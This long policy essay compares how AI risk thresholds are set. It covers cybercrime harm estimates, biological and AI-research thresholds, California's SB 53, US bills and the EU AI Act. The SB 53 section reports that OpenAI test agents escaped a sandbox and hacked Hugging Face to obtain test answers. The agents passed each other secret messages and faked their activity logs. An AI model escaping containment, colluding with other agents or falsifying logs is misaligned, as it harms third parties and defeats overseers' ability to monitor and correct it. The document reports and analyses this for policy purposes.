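| Public access | 1 | $13.6bn | $67.9bn | $135.8bn |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $7.9bn | $39.3bn | $78.7bn |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.06bn | $0.32bn | $0.63bn |
| Company staff only | about 0 | under $0.01bn | under $0.01bn | under $0.01bn |

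The multiplier for vetted customers varies because a government's hackers could pose as a legitimate business more easily than a petty criminal could.

Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with $1 billion, a figure from California's law on catastrophic AI risk. Dividing $1 billion by $67.9 billion gives about 1.5%, so a company would have to reduce exposure to 1.5% of what public access allows. The result is about 7% with the lowest baseline and 0.7% with the highest. They present 1.5% as a target for auditors to test and don't claim that any company's controls achieve it.

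### Which inputs are guesses

Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs themselves, including the number of attempts AI would add and all the exposure multipliers. The $500 billion and the 60% success rate have outside sources, although success in a simulated network isn't the same as success in real crime. They also chose the figures for the ten pathways to add up to $500 billion, so the breakdown isn't independent evidence about where the harm occurs.

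They acknowledge this and a further difficulty with the 60%. When they multiply the chances of getting through each stage of a similar attack, using figures from an earlier ransomware study, they get 8.4%, about a seventh of the 60%, though both figures are meant to estimate the same thing.

The estimate leaves out two things, one of which would lower the total and the other raise it. The first is the benefit of AI to defenders, which the estimate sets at zero, although a model that can find flaws can also help to fix them. About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing, common malware and other crimes that need little skill, where Anterola and colleagues think defensive AI is most mature. If defensive AI cancelled three quarters of the added harm from those crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

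The estimate also counts only additional attempts, which assumes that criminals who were already active gain nothing from the model. Suppose the existing attacks on large companies also began to succeed 60% of the time instead of 50%. The formula would then give $132 billion of harm with AI and $100 billion without it, so the added harm in that pathway would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion. Doing the same for the other five pathways where the assumed success rate rises would bring the total to about $164 billion.

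Anterola and colleagues draw only one strong conclusion, that public access would add more than $1 billion a year in harm. Under the central baseline, the AI model would have to increase cybercrime by just 0.2% for that to be true. I find this easy to believe, unless defenders gain as much as attackers do, but a harm model with ten pathways is hardly needed to show it. The conclusion about vetted access is more useful to a company deciding how to release a model, but it rests almost entirely on the guessed multipliers.

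### Why biology produced no number

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues would measure harm in casualties instead of dollars, but they don't put a value on any of the three terms. There have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so nobody can observe how many people try, how often they succeed or how much harm a success does. New victim surveys can correct even badly wrong cybercrime estimates, but experts on biological attacks can refine their guesses without ever having results to check them against.

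This gets worse because attackers have to complete several stages, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If four stages have chances of 50%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the overall chance is 0.05%. A model that supplies information making the first stage certain only doubles that, to 0.1%. A model can therefore do extremely well on tests of knowledge while most attackers still fail for lack of materials or hands-on skill. Alternative routes through a stage raise the chance of completing it. Two independent routes that each work 10% of the time give a 19% chance that at least one works.

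Existing tests mostly measure the information stages. Anthropic has run trials that cover more of the process. In these, Claude Opus 4 improved people's scores 1.82-fold and Opus 4.5 improved them 1.97-fold, just short of the twofold level Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals, so the differences may be noise. Anterola and colleagues conclude that no biological test yet covers the whole process, has been validated across companies and still leaves room for better models to score higher. They describe a future threshold based on expert estimates for the physical and practical stages, but can't yet apply it.

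### Why AI research has a speed limit instead

The harm from automated AI research is indirect and has no precedent, so Anterola and colleagues consider risk modelling infeasible here and measure the pace of progress instead. A company would reach their threshold if a model made AI progress at least five times faster than its past trend for at least three months.

They arrived at this by comparing company policies. OpenAI refers to fivefold progress over several months, and Anthropic to double the usual progress over a year. If "several months" means three, the two thresholds are equivalent, because each represents a gain of 12 months over the normal pace. Five times the normal pace for three months yields 15 months' worth of progress, and double the pace for a year yields 24.

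They measure progress with an index that combines many benchmarks. Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of the index, 16 points above the model Anthropic had released 134 days earlier. That is about 43.6 points a year, compared with an earlier trend of 16.4, so progress was 2.7 times as fast, well short of five times.

This threshold is easy to check but isn't tied to any amount of harm. The index would be the same whether a fivefold speed-up led to a disaster or to better medicines. The threshold is a capability threshold for the rate of change, and five times is the right number only if companies' existing promises are taken as the starting point.

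### An annual total and a limit for one incident

The $1 billion in California's law is damage from a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a year's losses from a very large number of incidents. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and say they use $1 billion only as a rough reference point. I think the mismatch matters more than that suggests, because comparing single incidents gives a very different result.

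On their figures, AI would lead to 1.92 million additional successful phishing attacks a year. At $10,000 each, these would cost $19.2 billion, but each attack would fall far below the legal limit. Only two of the ten pathways have an average loss above $1 billion: disruption of critical infrastructure, at $3 billion, and attacks on a whole country, at $10 billion. The inputs for these two imply about 0.0026 additional successes a year, or one every 380 years. The expected loss from them is about $10 million a year, a hundredth of the benchmark that the overall total exceeds 68 times over.

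Whether harm is counted per year or per incident can therefore matter more than the tenfold uncertainty in the baseline. The result doesn't show that the model is safe, however. Anterola and colleagues kept their inputs for the most skilled attackers small and had little reason to refine them, since those inputs barely affect the total. Averages also hide unusually costly cases, and some attacks in the other eight pathways would surely exceed $1 billion.

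A proper comparison with a single-incident limit needs a probability. A regulator might, for example, prohibit a model from adding more than a one-in-1,000 chance per year of an incident costing over $1 billion. One additional incident every 380 years would break that rule, even though the expected loss is only $10 million a year.

According to GovAI, regulators in other industries often set one limit for the risk to an individual and another for single events that kill many people. They may also set a maximum frequency for accidents that kill at least ten people, at least 100, and so on. AI regulators could do the same for financial losses, limiting both the yearly total and the frequency of very large losses. They would then have to agree on the frequencies, which has been hard elsewhere. Across the industries and countries GovAI cites, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing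 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

### A trigger that doesn't use the dollars

Although Anterola and colleagues estimate harm in dollars, the threshold they propose for cyberattacks is a capability test. A company should strengthen its safeguards once a model can complete the 32-step network task at all, within a fixed computing budget. They add higher levels for finding new software flaws and for breaking into well-protected targets. They say explicitly that the lowest level doesn't depend on the dollar estimate and would still apply if that estimate were revised.

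Their reason is that no model before 2026 had completed the task, so the first success marks a real change. A first success is also harder to dispute than a chosen pass rate such as 5%. A shared test would have helped in April 2026, when OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards, while Anthropic had no cyber threshold to apply to Mythos Preview, which did better on the task. Both models would have met the proposed threshold.

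Whether a model can do the task "at all" depends partly on how it is tested. Models complete more of the task with a larger computing budget, so a model that fails today might succeed with more computation. To avoid relying on one lucky attempt, Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success always puts the lower end above zero, at about 0.25% for one success in ten attempts. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would have about a 10% chance of meeting the threshold in ten attempts and a 63% chance in 100, so the result depends partly on the number of attempts.

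The dollar estimate also doesn't support a threshold at this point. Anterola and colleagues still calculate about $49.9 billion a year in added harm for a model that never completes the network task, because they keep the same assumptions about phishing and other simple crimes. If the limit were $1 billion, such a model would already be far over it. The test may be a good warning of more serious attacks, but it isn't the capability threshold that GovAI's third step would produce from a limit on total harm.

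### Poor data, or a need for capabilities?

As with the power cut, the limit can be stated without mentioning capabilities. They become relevant when we predict *N*, *P* and *h* for a model that nobody has used yet. Better records of past attacks would improve the baseline, but they couldn't show how a new model differs from the last one. The obvious way to find out is to test the new model's abilities, so capability seems hard to remove from the assignment rule when the aim is to forecast harm.

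The final threshold still doesn't have to be a capability. With good data on how test scores relate to losses, a regulator could set the limit in dollars and use the test to estimate whether a model would exceed it, replacing the test when a better one came along. This isn't possible yet for cybercrime, mostly because the data are poor. Total losses could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so even a rise of $67.9 billion would be difficult to detect. Researchers would need separate records for each pathway, from sources such as insurance claims or ransom payments.

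A company could also learn about some harms without testing specific abilities. It could release a model to a small group, measure how much fraud followed, and expand access only if losses stayed low. This might work for phishing, where there would be plenty of cases within months. It would fail for attacks that happen once in several centuries, and for biological weapons, where the company would get data only after people had died. In those cases, better record-keeping won't remove the need for capability tests, and estimating harm from the test results will still depend on expert judgement.

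## California's law on catastrophic AI risk and the Hugging Face intrusion

In SB 53, California's legislators set a limit in deaths and dollars without waiting for reliable estimates of AI risk. The law is the source of the $1 billion that Anterola and colleagues used as a reference point, and OpenAI wrote its second framework partly to comply with it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. By July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's computers, and a state official concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report the intrusion.

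### A limit in people and property

The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property losses above $1 billion, in a single incident. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as property loss.

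None of these units refers to what a model can do, and an official could apply them just as well to a dam failure. But the definition is crude as a severity scale. It has a single level, and it treats deaths and serious injuries alike, so 51 serious injuries exceed the limit but 50 deaths do not. It also counts harm to people and property separately, so an incident that kills 45 people and destroys $900 million of property reaches neither limit. An earlier version of the bill set the limit at 100 deaths, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and the findings at the start of the law include no reason for choosing 50.

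The definition sets a risk threshold without stating a probability, so "foreseeable and material" could mean one chance in ten or one in 10,000. It also leaves "single incident" undefined. If an agent stole $2 million from each of 600 companies over a month, the $1.2 billion total would exceed the limit only if the thefts counted as one incident. Insurers face the same question when they decide what counts as one event.

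### Three acts that bring capability in

Even a very large loss of life counts under the law only if the model (1) gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; (2) acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or (3) evades the control of its developer or user.

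If a frontier model miscalculated drug doses and 60 hospital patients died, the deaths would fall outside the law's definition, because a careless error isn't murder or assault and the model wouldn't have evaded anyone's control. The definition would cover the deaths if the same model had killed 60 patients by attacking the hospital's computers on its own initiative. Deleting the three acts from the law would extend the definition to dosing errors, faulty bridge designs and other accidents.

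*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, presents the case for naming the acts. Experts convened by Newsom had advised policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. This is close to OpenAI's requirement that a risk be "net new". SB 53 accordingly excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data. A company therefore can't escape the law by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same instructions, although that argument might work under Meta's test of whether a model "uniquely" enables an attack.

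The committee wrote that each of the three acts "represents a capability" that used to require expert knowledge. An earlier draft had a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities", which legislators folded into the definition of catastrophic risk. The committee's description fits theft less well, because many thieves aren't experts. The law's wording also refers to what a model does, and investigators can establish that a model carried out an attack without testing its abilities. The acts are perhaps best seen as behaviours that legislators chose because they were worried about capabilities.

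A company that has to judge the risk in advance must consider a model's capabilities. SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to decide whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The state sets the amount of harm and companies choose the capability levels, which is roughly the division GovAI recommends. But the law doesn't require companies to show how they derived the capability levels from the amount of harm. OpenAI's tiers hardly changed when its harm limit fell, which suggests that this step is easy to skip.

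### A limit on computation decides who is covered

SB 53 applies to frontier models, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A company that has trained one, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates together have annual revenue above $500 million, it is a large frontier developer and has further duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

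Training computation is a rough stand-in for capability. Two models could carry out identical attacks and kill the same number of people, one trained with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations and the other with 1.1 × 10²⁶. The law would require a report only for the second attack. It encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require them to.

The committee expected this proxy to weaken as training becomes more efficient, and according to the law's findings, models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks. The chapter protecting whistleblowers already drops part of the condition by applying the same harm limits of 50 people and $1 billion to any foundation model, although the employer must still be a frontier developer. The same harm limits can evidently be used with different rules about which models are covered.

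### What companies must report

Under SB 53, frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Kind of incident | What has to happen | Harm required |
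|---|---|---|
| Theft or tampering | Someone accesses, changes or takes a frontier model's weights without authorisation | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk materialises | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage |
| Loss of control | People lose control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but the event must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

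The harm required for an incident to be reportable varies widely with the cause. If a company loses control of its model, one broken arm is enough, but $900 million of property damage with no injuries is not, unless the incident also involves deception. Deception is the only kind of incident that can be reportable before it causes harm. Companies had opposed a broader bill, and legislators responded partly by limiting some kinds of incident to those that cause harm, according to the committee's analysis.

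### The intrusion

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Researchers had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, a closed computing environment without internet access (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test, apparently without any person telling them to.

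Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help, days before OpenAI connected it to its own test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged responsibility on 21 July. A later investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that the agents had left each other secret messages on a message board and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack.

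Nobody was hurt, and Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the event "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

### Applying the four definitions

**Theft or tampering.** The agents were looking for test answers, not model weights. Even if they had taken weights, nobody was injured, so this definition doesn't apply.

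The agents seem to have done two of the three listed acts, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful oversight and evaded their developer's control. The intrusion fell outside the definition of catastrophic risk only because it caused far less harm than the definition requires. The harm requirement mentions only people and property, so removing the definition's references to capability would have made no difference.

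SB 53 doesn't define **loss of control**, but the term probably covers agents that leave a test environment and attack a third party's computers. Here too, the law applies only if the incident causes death or bodily injury.

The official reading is open to dispute on the definition that covers deception. One of its several conditions is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this was uncertain because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The case for deception became much stronger in late August, after Snow had given the state's view, when METR and Redwood reported the faked logs.

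The deception must also occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reads the law as expressly excluding the sort of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, and the wording seems to favour them. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking inside a closed environment, but no one has reported that it designed the test to see whether agents would fake logs or attack a real company. The exclusion also applies only to deception. The loss-of-control definition has no such exception, so it could still cover a model that escaped from an evaluation and injured someone.

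The last condition, a demonstration of "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena consider a break-in with little financial damage far from an event that kills 50 people or costs $1 billion. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases what it could do in theory, so a loose reading would make the condition meaningless.

There is also a reasonable case that the intrusion did materially increase catastrophic risk. OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking abilities High, a level it ties to far more harm than the law's 50 casualties. If a model with those abilities also escapes its controls and attacks an outside company, the risk looks materially higher than before. One could object that the abilities were already known and that Hugging Face was a much easier target than a power grid. SB 53 doesn't specify a baseline for the increase,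 so both readings are possible.

Snow's conclusion is therefore defensible, but it depends mostly on this one judgement, which requires somebody to estimate what the same agents could have done to a hospital or a bank. The only kind of incident that requires no harm is also the one whose assignment rule depends most on capability. Arnold and Llerena also point out that the state may need the details of an event to tell whether it shows increased risk, and the report is supposed to provide those details.

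### Whether the law should have covered it

The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not meant to force AI companies to report "every cybersecurity incident". This is a fair description of the law and a sensible aim, since AI companies presumably have routine incidents such as stolen passwords and fake invoices, and an emergency office has little use for reports about them. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends the narrow approach because it bases rules on demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones.

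But a law could leave out ordinary attacks on AI companies and still cover attacks carried out by their models. The intrusion was also a demonstrated risk by most standards. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee, said at the August hearing that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds for an incident report when the law passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. If no company files a report, outsiders can't tell whether there was nothing to report or companies interpreted the definitions in their own favor.

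State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the intrusion. That bill, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required safety measures before training began, the ability to shut a model down completely, and outside audits. Its reporting rule would have applied to events that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even without injury or deception. These included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested and a critical failure of the controls on a model.

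The intrusion fits that description better than it fits anything in SB 53, so Wiener is probably right. However, SB 1047 also required proof that the risk of critical harm had increased, which is close to the condition causing trouble now, so OpenAI could have disputed the point in 2026 under either text.

In his veto message, quoted in the committee's analysis, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models and ignored whether a system was operating in a high-risk environment. SB 53 still has a computation threshold, and it doesn't do much more to address the second objection, which concerns affordances and exposure. Its definitions of an incident would treat an agent with access to a water plant like one with access to a spreadsheet until somebody was hurt, unless an official considered the difference when judging increased risk.

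### Three ways to widen reporting

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for potential serious incidents. It would define these as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. One critic quoted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) suggested that the cost of such monitoring might also hold back OpenAI's smaller competitors.

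OpenAI's definition requires no particular amount of harm and would clearly cover the Hugging Face intrusion, but it may be too closely fitted to that event. It might miss an agent that emptied a stranger's bank account or shut down a pumping station, because neither act necessarily compromises confidential information. Extending the law to models in training would help with models that haven't yet used 10²⁶ operations, but it wouldn't have been enough in July, when the main obstacle was the lack of injury or damage. SB 53's definitions of an incident don't require a model to be on sale, and its report form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

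Arnold and Llerena would instead base reporting on what governments could learn. Companies would report events that were unexpected, showed advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or revealed failures of safety and security. The narrower, harm-based categories would apply only to more burdensome disclosures. This seems right for a light reporting duty, since a one-page report about a harmless event takes little work. But it again makes capabilities part of the test for which events must be reported, and regulators would have to keep revising the list. Arnold and Llerena accept this and want agencies to have the power to revise it.

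GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published on 18 September, recommends requiring companies to report near misses, including those during training, evaluation and internal use. It also calls for independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, rules on what data companies must preserve, and trials of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the Hugging Face intrusion, but GovAI notes that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation either.

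According to Mission Local, OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, but METR and Redwood could examine only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess how well the company had responded. A report under SB 53 might have added very little, because it needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model.

Near misses are harder to define than injuries. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts any event that could have caused harm as a near miss, but almost any error by a capable agent could have caused harm under some circumstances. A regulator could instead require a report whenever a model acts outside the environment its developer has set for it, so that no one would have to estimate the model's abilities or the possible damage.

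That rule would help officials decide which incidents must be reported, but not how to rank them. The agent that sent questions to an outside chatbot in September and the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would both qualify. GovAI proposes independent investigations of "sufficiently serious" near misses. To choose those cases, officials would still have to judge how severe the harm could have been, which would require assessing the agents' abilities and access.

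A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the review required by the law is limited to three definitions that concern who is covered: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It doesn't have to review the limits of 50 people and $1 billion or the four kinds of incident. On 10 November the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents among the things California would need to do.

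### Other states and Congress

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident as California does, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, according to Arnold and Llerena. The Hugging Face intrusion would therefore raise the same difficulties under those laws. New York requires faster reporting, within 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

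Anthropic reused the numbers in a draft federal bill that it showed to members of Congress in 2026. Politico obtained the draft, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. SB 1047 used different limits and a more open-ended list of harms.

| Law or bill | Harm limit | What the harm must come from |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Mass casualties or, for cyberattacks and crimes, at least $500 million in damage | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a model with limited human oversight; other grave harms of comparable severity |
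| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Expert-level help with the same kinds of weapon; cyberattacks and certain crimes without meaningful oversight; evading control |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, with the risk foreseeable and imminent | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; evading the developer's control |

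The last category in SB 1047 comes closer than anything else in these texts to defining scope without reference to capabilities. It would have covered a disaster that nobody had thought to list, as long as it was grave enough. But it was vague, so a company couldn't have known in advance what "comparable severity" included, especially since the bill gave no number for mass casualties.

In SB 53, the harm limit helps determine what a company must assess and report, but in Anthropic's draft it determines whether the government may block a model. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed the risk, and that the court would not defer to the department or to the independent evaluators. Proving that an unreleased model poses an imminent risk of 51 casualties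 requires the kind of forecast that Anterola and colleagues couldn't make for biological weapons. Anthropic has promised to revise the draft's wording on overriding state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would give the government more power. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, and its original version, introduced in July, set different duties for developers of different sizes, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. If nobody can estimate the harm well, an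 approval system would probably keep more models off the market than Anthropic's draft would. The burden of proof may therefore matter more than whether the threshold is 50 deaths or 100.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, refers to capabilities most directly. It would let the government impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" on companies without showing that a particular number of people might die. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could presumably claim its losses under this rule, even if they were a tiny fraction of $1 billion, and a court could calculate them without knowing how capable the agents were.

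## The European Union: four different bases for risk levels in one system

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, ranks risk on four bases. It sorts AI systems by what people use them for. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than a set amount of computation. Under a Code of Practice written for the Act, developers define risk levels by capability. Companies must also report serious incidents, which the Act defines by harm. A product can therefore move to a higher level on one basis without changing level on the other three.

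### Levels set by use

The Act bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring. The next level covers high-risk systems, which include safety components of regulated products such as lifts, and systems for listed purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring and running critical infrastructure. For some other systems, the Act imposes only transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. It imposes few duties or none for the rest.

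A tool that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk whether it runs on a frontier model or a small statistical one. The tiers reflect lawmakers' judgement about which uses tend to hurt people, not a measurement of how much harm a particular system does. However, a provider can keep a listed system out of the high-risk tier by documenting that that particular system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights.

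The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

### Models without a purpose

The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, based a system's risk level on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider has in mind. This works for a program that reads X-rays but works badly for a language model, because people may use the same model to write a birthday poem and to screen job applicants.

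Each way of applying the risk tiers to a general-purpose model had a flaw. Classifying the model by its most dangerous possible use would have made nearly every such model high-risk, even when it was used to write poems. Classifying it by its declared purpose would have let developers avoid the rules by not declaring one. Putting all the obligations on the customer would have made a small recruitment firm responsible for training data it had never seen.

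When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the Parliament and member governments were still working on the text, and the governments had already begun drafting separate provisions for general-purpose AI. In June 2023, the Parliament added duties for the makers of foundation models. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that the law should regulate uses of AI and leave the models themselves to codes of conduct. The December compromise kept the use-based tiers for AI systems and added separate rules for general-purpose models.

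The same difficulty arose again in 2026, when lawmakers banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A ban based on intended purpose would have covered apps built to make such images but missed general image generators that can also make them. The ban, which has applied since 2 December, therefore also covers a system whose "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result, if it lacks adequate safeguards. Even the part of the Act based on use now refers to capabilities, though only in combination with missing safeguards. Developers may still build the underlying technical ability, according to the amending regulation's preamble.

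### Computation as a stand-in for capability

The Act presumes systemic risk in a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the figure in California's law. It defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, in a passage that Emergo by UL quotes. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to things like public health and safety, and it must be able to spread widely.

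Capability is therefore part of the definition, and the standard rises as the most advanced models improve. Suppose a model that could help someone poison a city's water is among the best in the world in 2026, and by 2029 a hundred models are better. The possible death toll is the same and more people can get this kind of help, but on a literal reading the risk may no longer be "specific to" high-impact capabilities. Meta's test of whether a model "uniquely" enables an attack has a similar flaw. Without the reference to capabilities, the definition would cover any widespread serious harm from a general-purpose model, including harm from old and mediocre ones.

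The computation figure has the opposite problem, because it stays fixed as frontier models advance. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter said they had assumed that the rules for systemic risk would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. But they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They suggested raising the figure, giving companies a quick way to contest the presumption, or using criteria other than computation, including capability. The 2026 amendments did not change the figure.

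### What the Code requires of a tier

Developers can voluntarily follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) to show that they meet their duties for models with systemic risk. Those who follow it must set measurable systemic risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. The tiers "are defined in terms of model capabilities" and may also use a model's propensities (what it tends to do), risk estimates, or "other suitable metrics".

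The Code specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Tiers for these risks must refer to capabilities and may also include other measures. A company could write a tier for a model that can break into a well-protected network unaided and adds more than a 1% yearly chance of €1 billion in damage, but it couldn't define the tier by the chance of damage alone. For any other systemic risk, a developer may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable, so the Code allows a threshold based only on harm for those risks. METR's template for companies also refers to capability, with an example tier for a model that can carry out cyberattacks autonomously at a given level of sophistication.

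Elsewhere, the Code does require developers to consider harm, by estimating the probability and severity of each systemic risk. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* contrasts this with the usual practice of only comparing test results with capability thresholds. Developers must also justify how their tiers keep the risk acceptable, which California's law does not require.

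However, developers can give the estimate as a label such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of, for example, multiplying a range of percentages by a range of euros. They must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, but they set that limit themselves, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. A company could probably satisfy the wording with a capability tier and a paragraph explaining why the danger seems moderate.

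### One death is enough

A serious incident, under Article 3(49) of the Act, is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- someone's death or serious damage to their health
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure that can't be reversed
- a breach of legal obligations meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

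The 2026 amendments didn't change this definition. It doesn't mention any capability. One death is enough to meet it, whereas California's harm threshold requires more than 50 casualties. It also covers a broader range of harms, including discrimination and pollution. But it has only one level, and the Act doesn't define "serious".

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the fullest official explanation, though it covers only high-risk systems and leaves out general-purpose models. Harm to health can be serious if it puts someone in hospital or prolongs a stay. A disruption is irreversible if, for instance, it destroys a power substation that would take years to replace or corrupts patient records that nobody can reconstruct. The Commission interprets the rights category as covering only significant interference on a large scale, such as a recruitment system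 that excludes people by ethnicity.

Under the test for property, damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the thing for its intended purpose, and it should "in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price". A ruined €200 bicycle would meet this test, but €40 million of damage to a €1 billion factory would not, because it comes to only 4%. A percentage of the purchase price reflects how badly an object is damaged better than how much anyone lost. The Commission would also consider effects on livelihoods and the surrounding area, and according to a footnote, seriousness should generally reflect the scale and monetary value of the harm, so an official could avoid the most absurd results.

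The duty to report serious incidents depends on the other classifications, because it covers only providers of high-risk systems and of models that pose systemic risk. If a small model in an unlisted use contributes to a death, the death meets the definition of harm, but the Act requires no report. Even for high-risk systems, the duty probably has no effect yet. It formally began on 2 August 2026, but the rules that decide which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

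The duty for models with systemic risk already applies, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce it since August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

### A chatbot becomes an agent

Suppose a company trains a language model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and sells it as a chatbot. A year later, the company connects the same model to a web browser, a payment card and its customers' email accounts so that the model can book travel and pay bills.

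| Basis | As a chatbot | With the new tools | What could change the classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Transparency duties | The same | Someone adopts it for a listed purpose, such as recruitment |
| Training computation | Systemic risk presumed | The same | Nothing about the tools, since the model is already over the line |
| Code's risk tiers | Below the company's highest cyber tier | Company must reassess, and the tier may rise | Tests of what the model can do with the tools |
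| Serious incidents | None so far | None until harm occurs | A death, a hospital stay or another listed harm |

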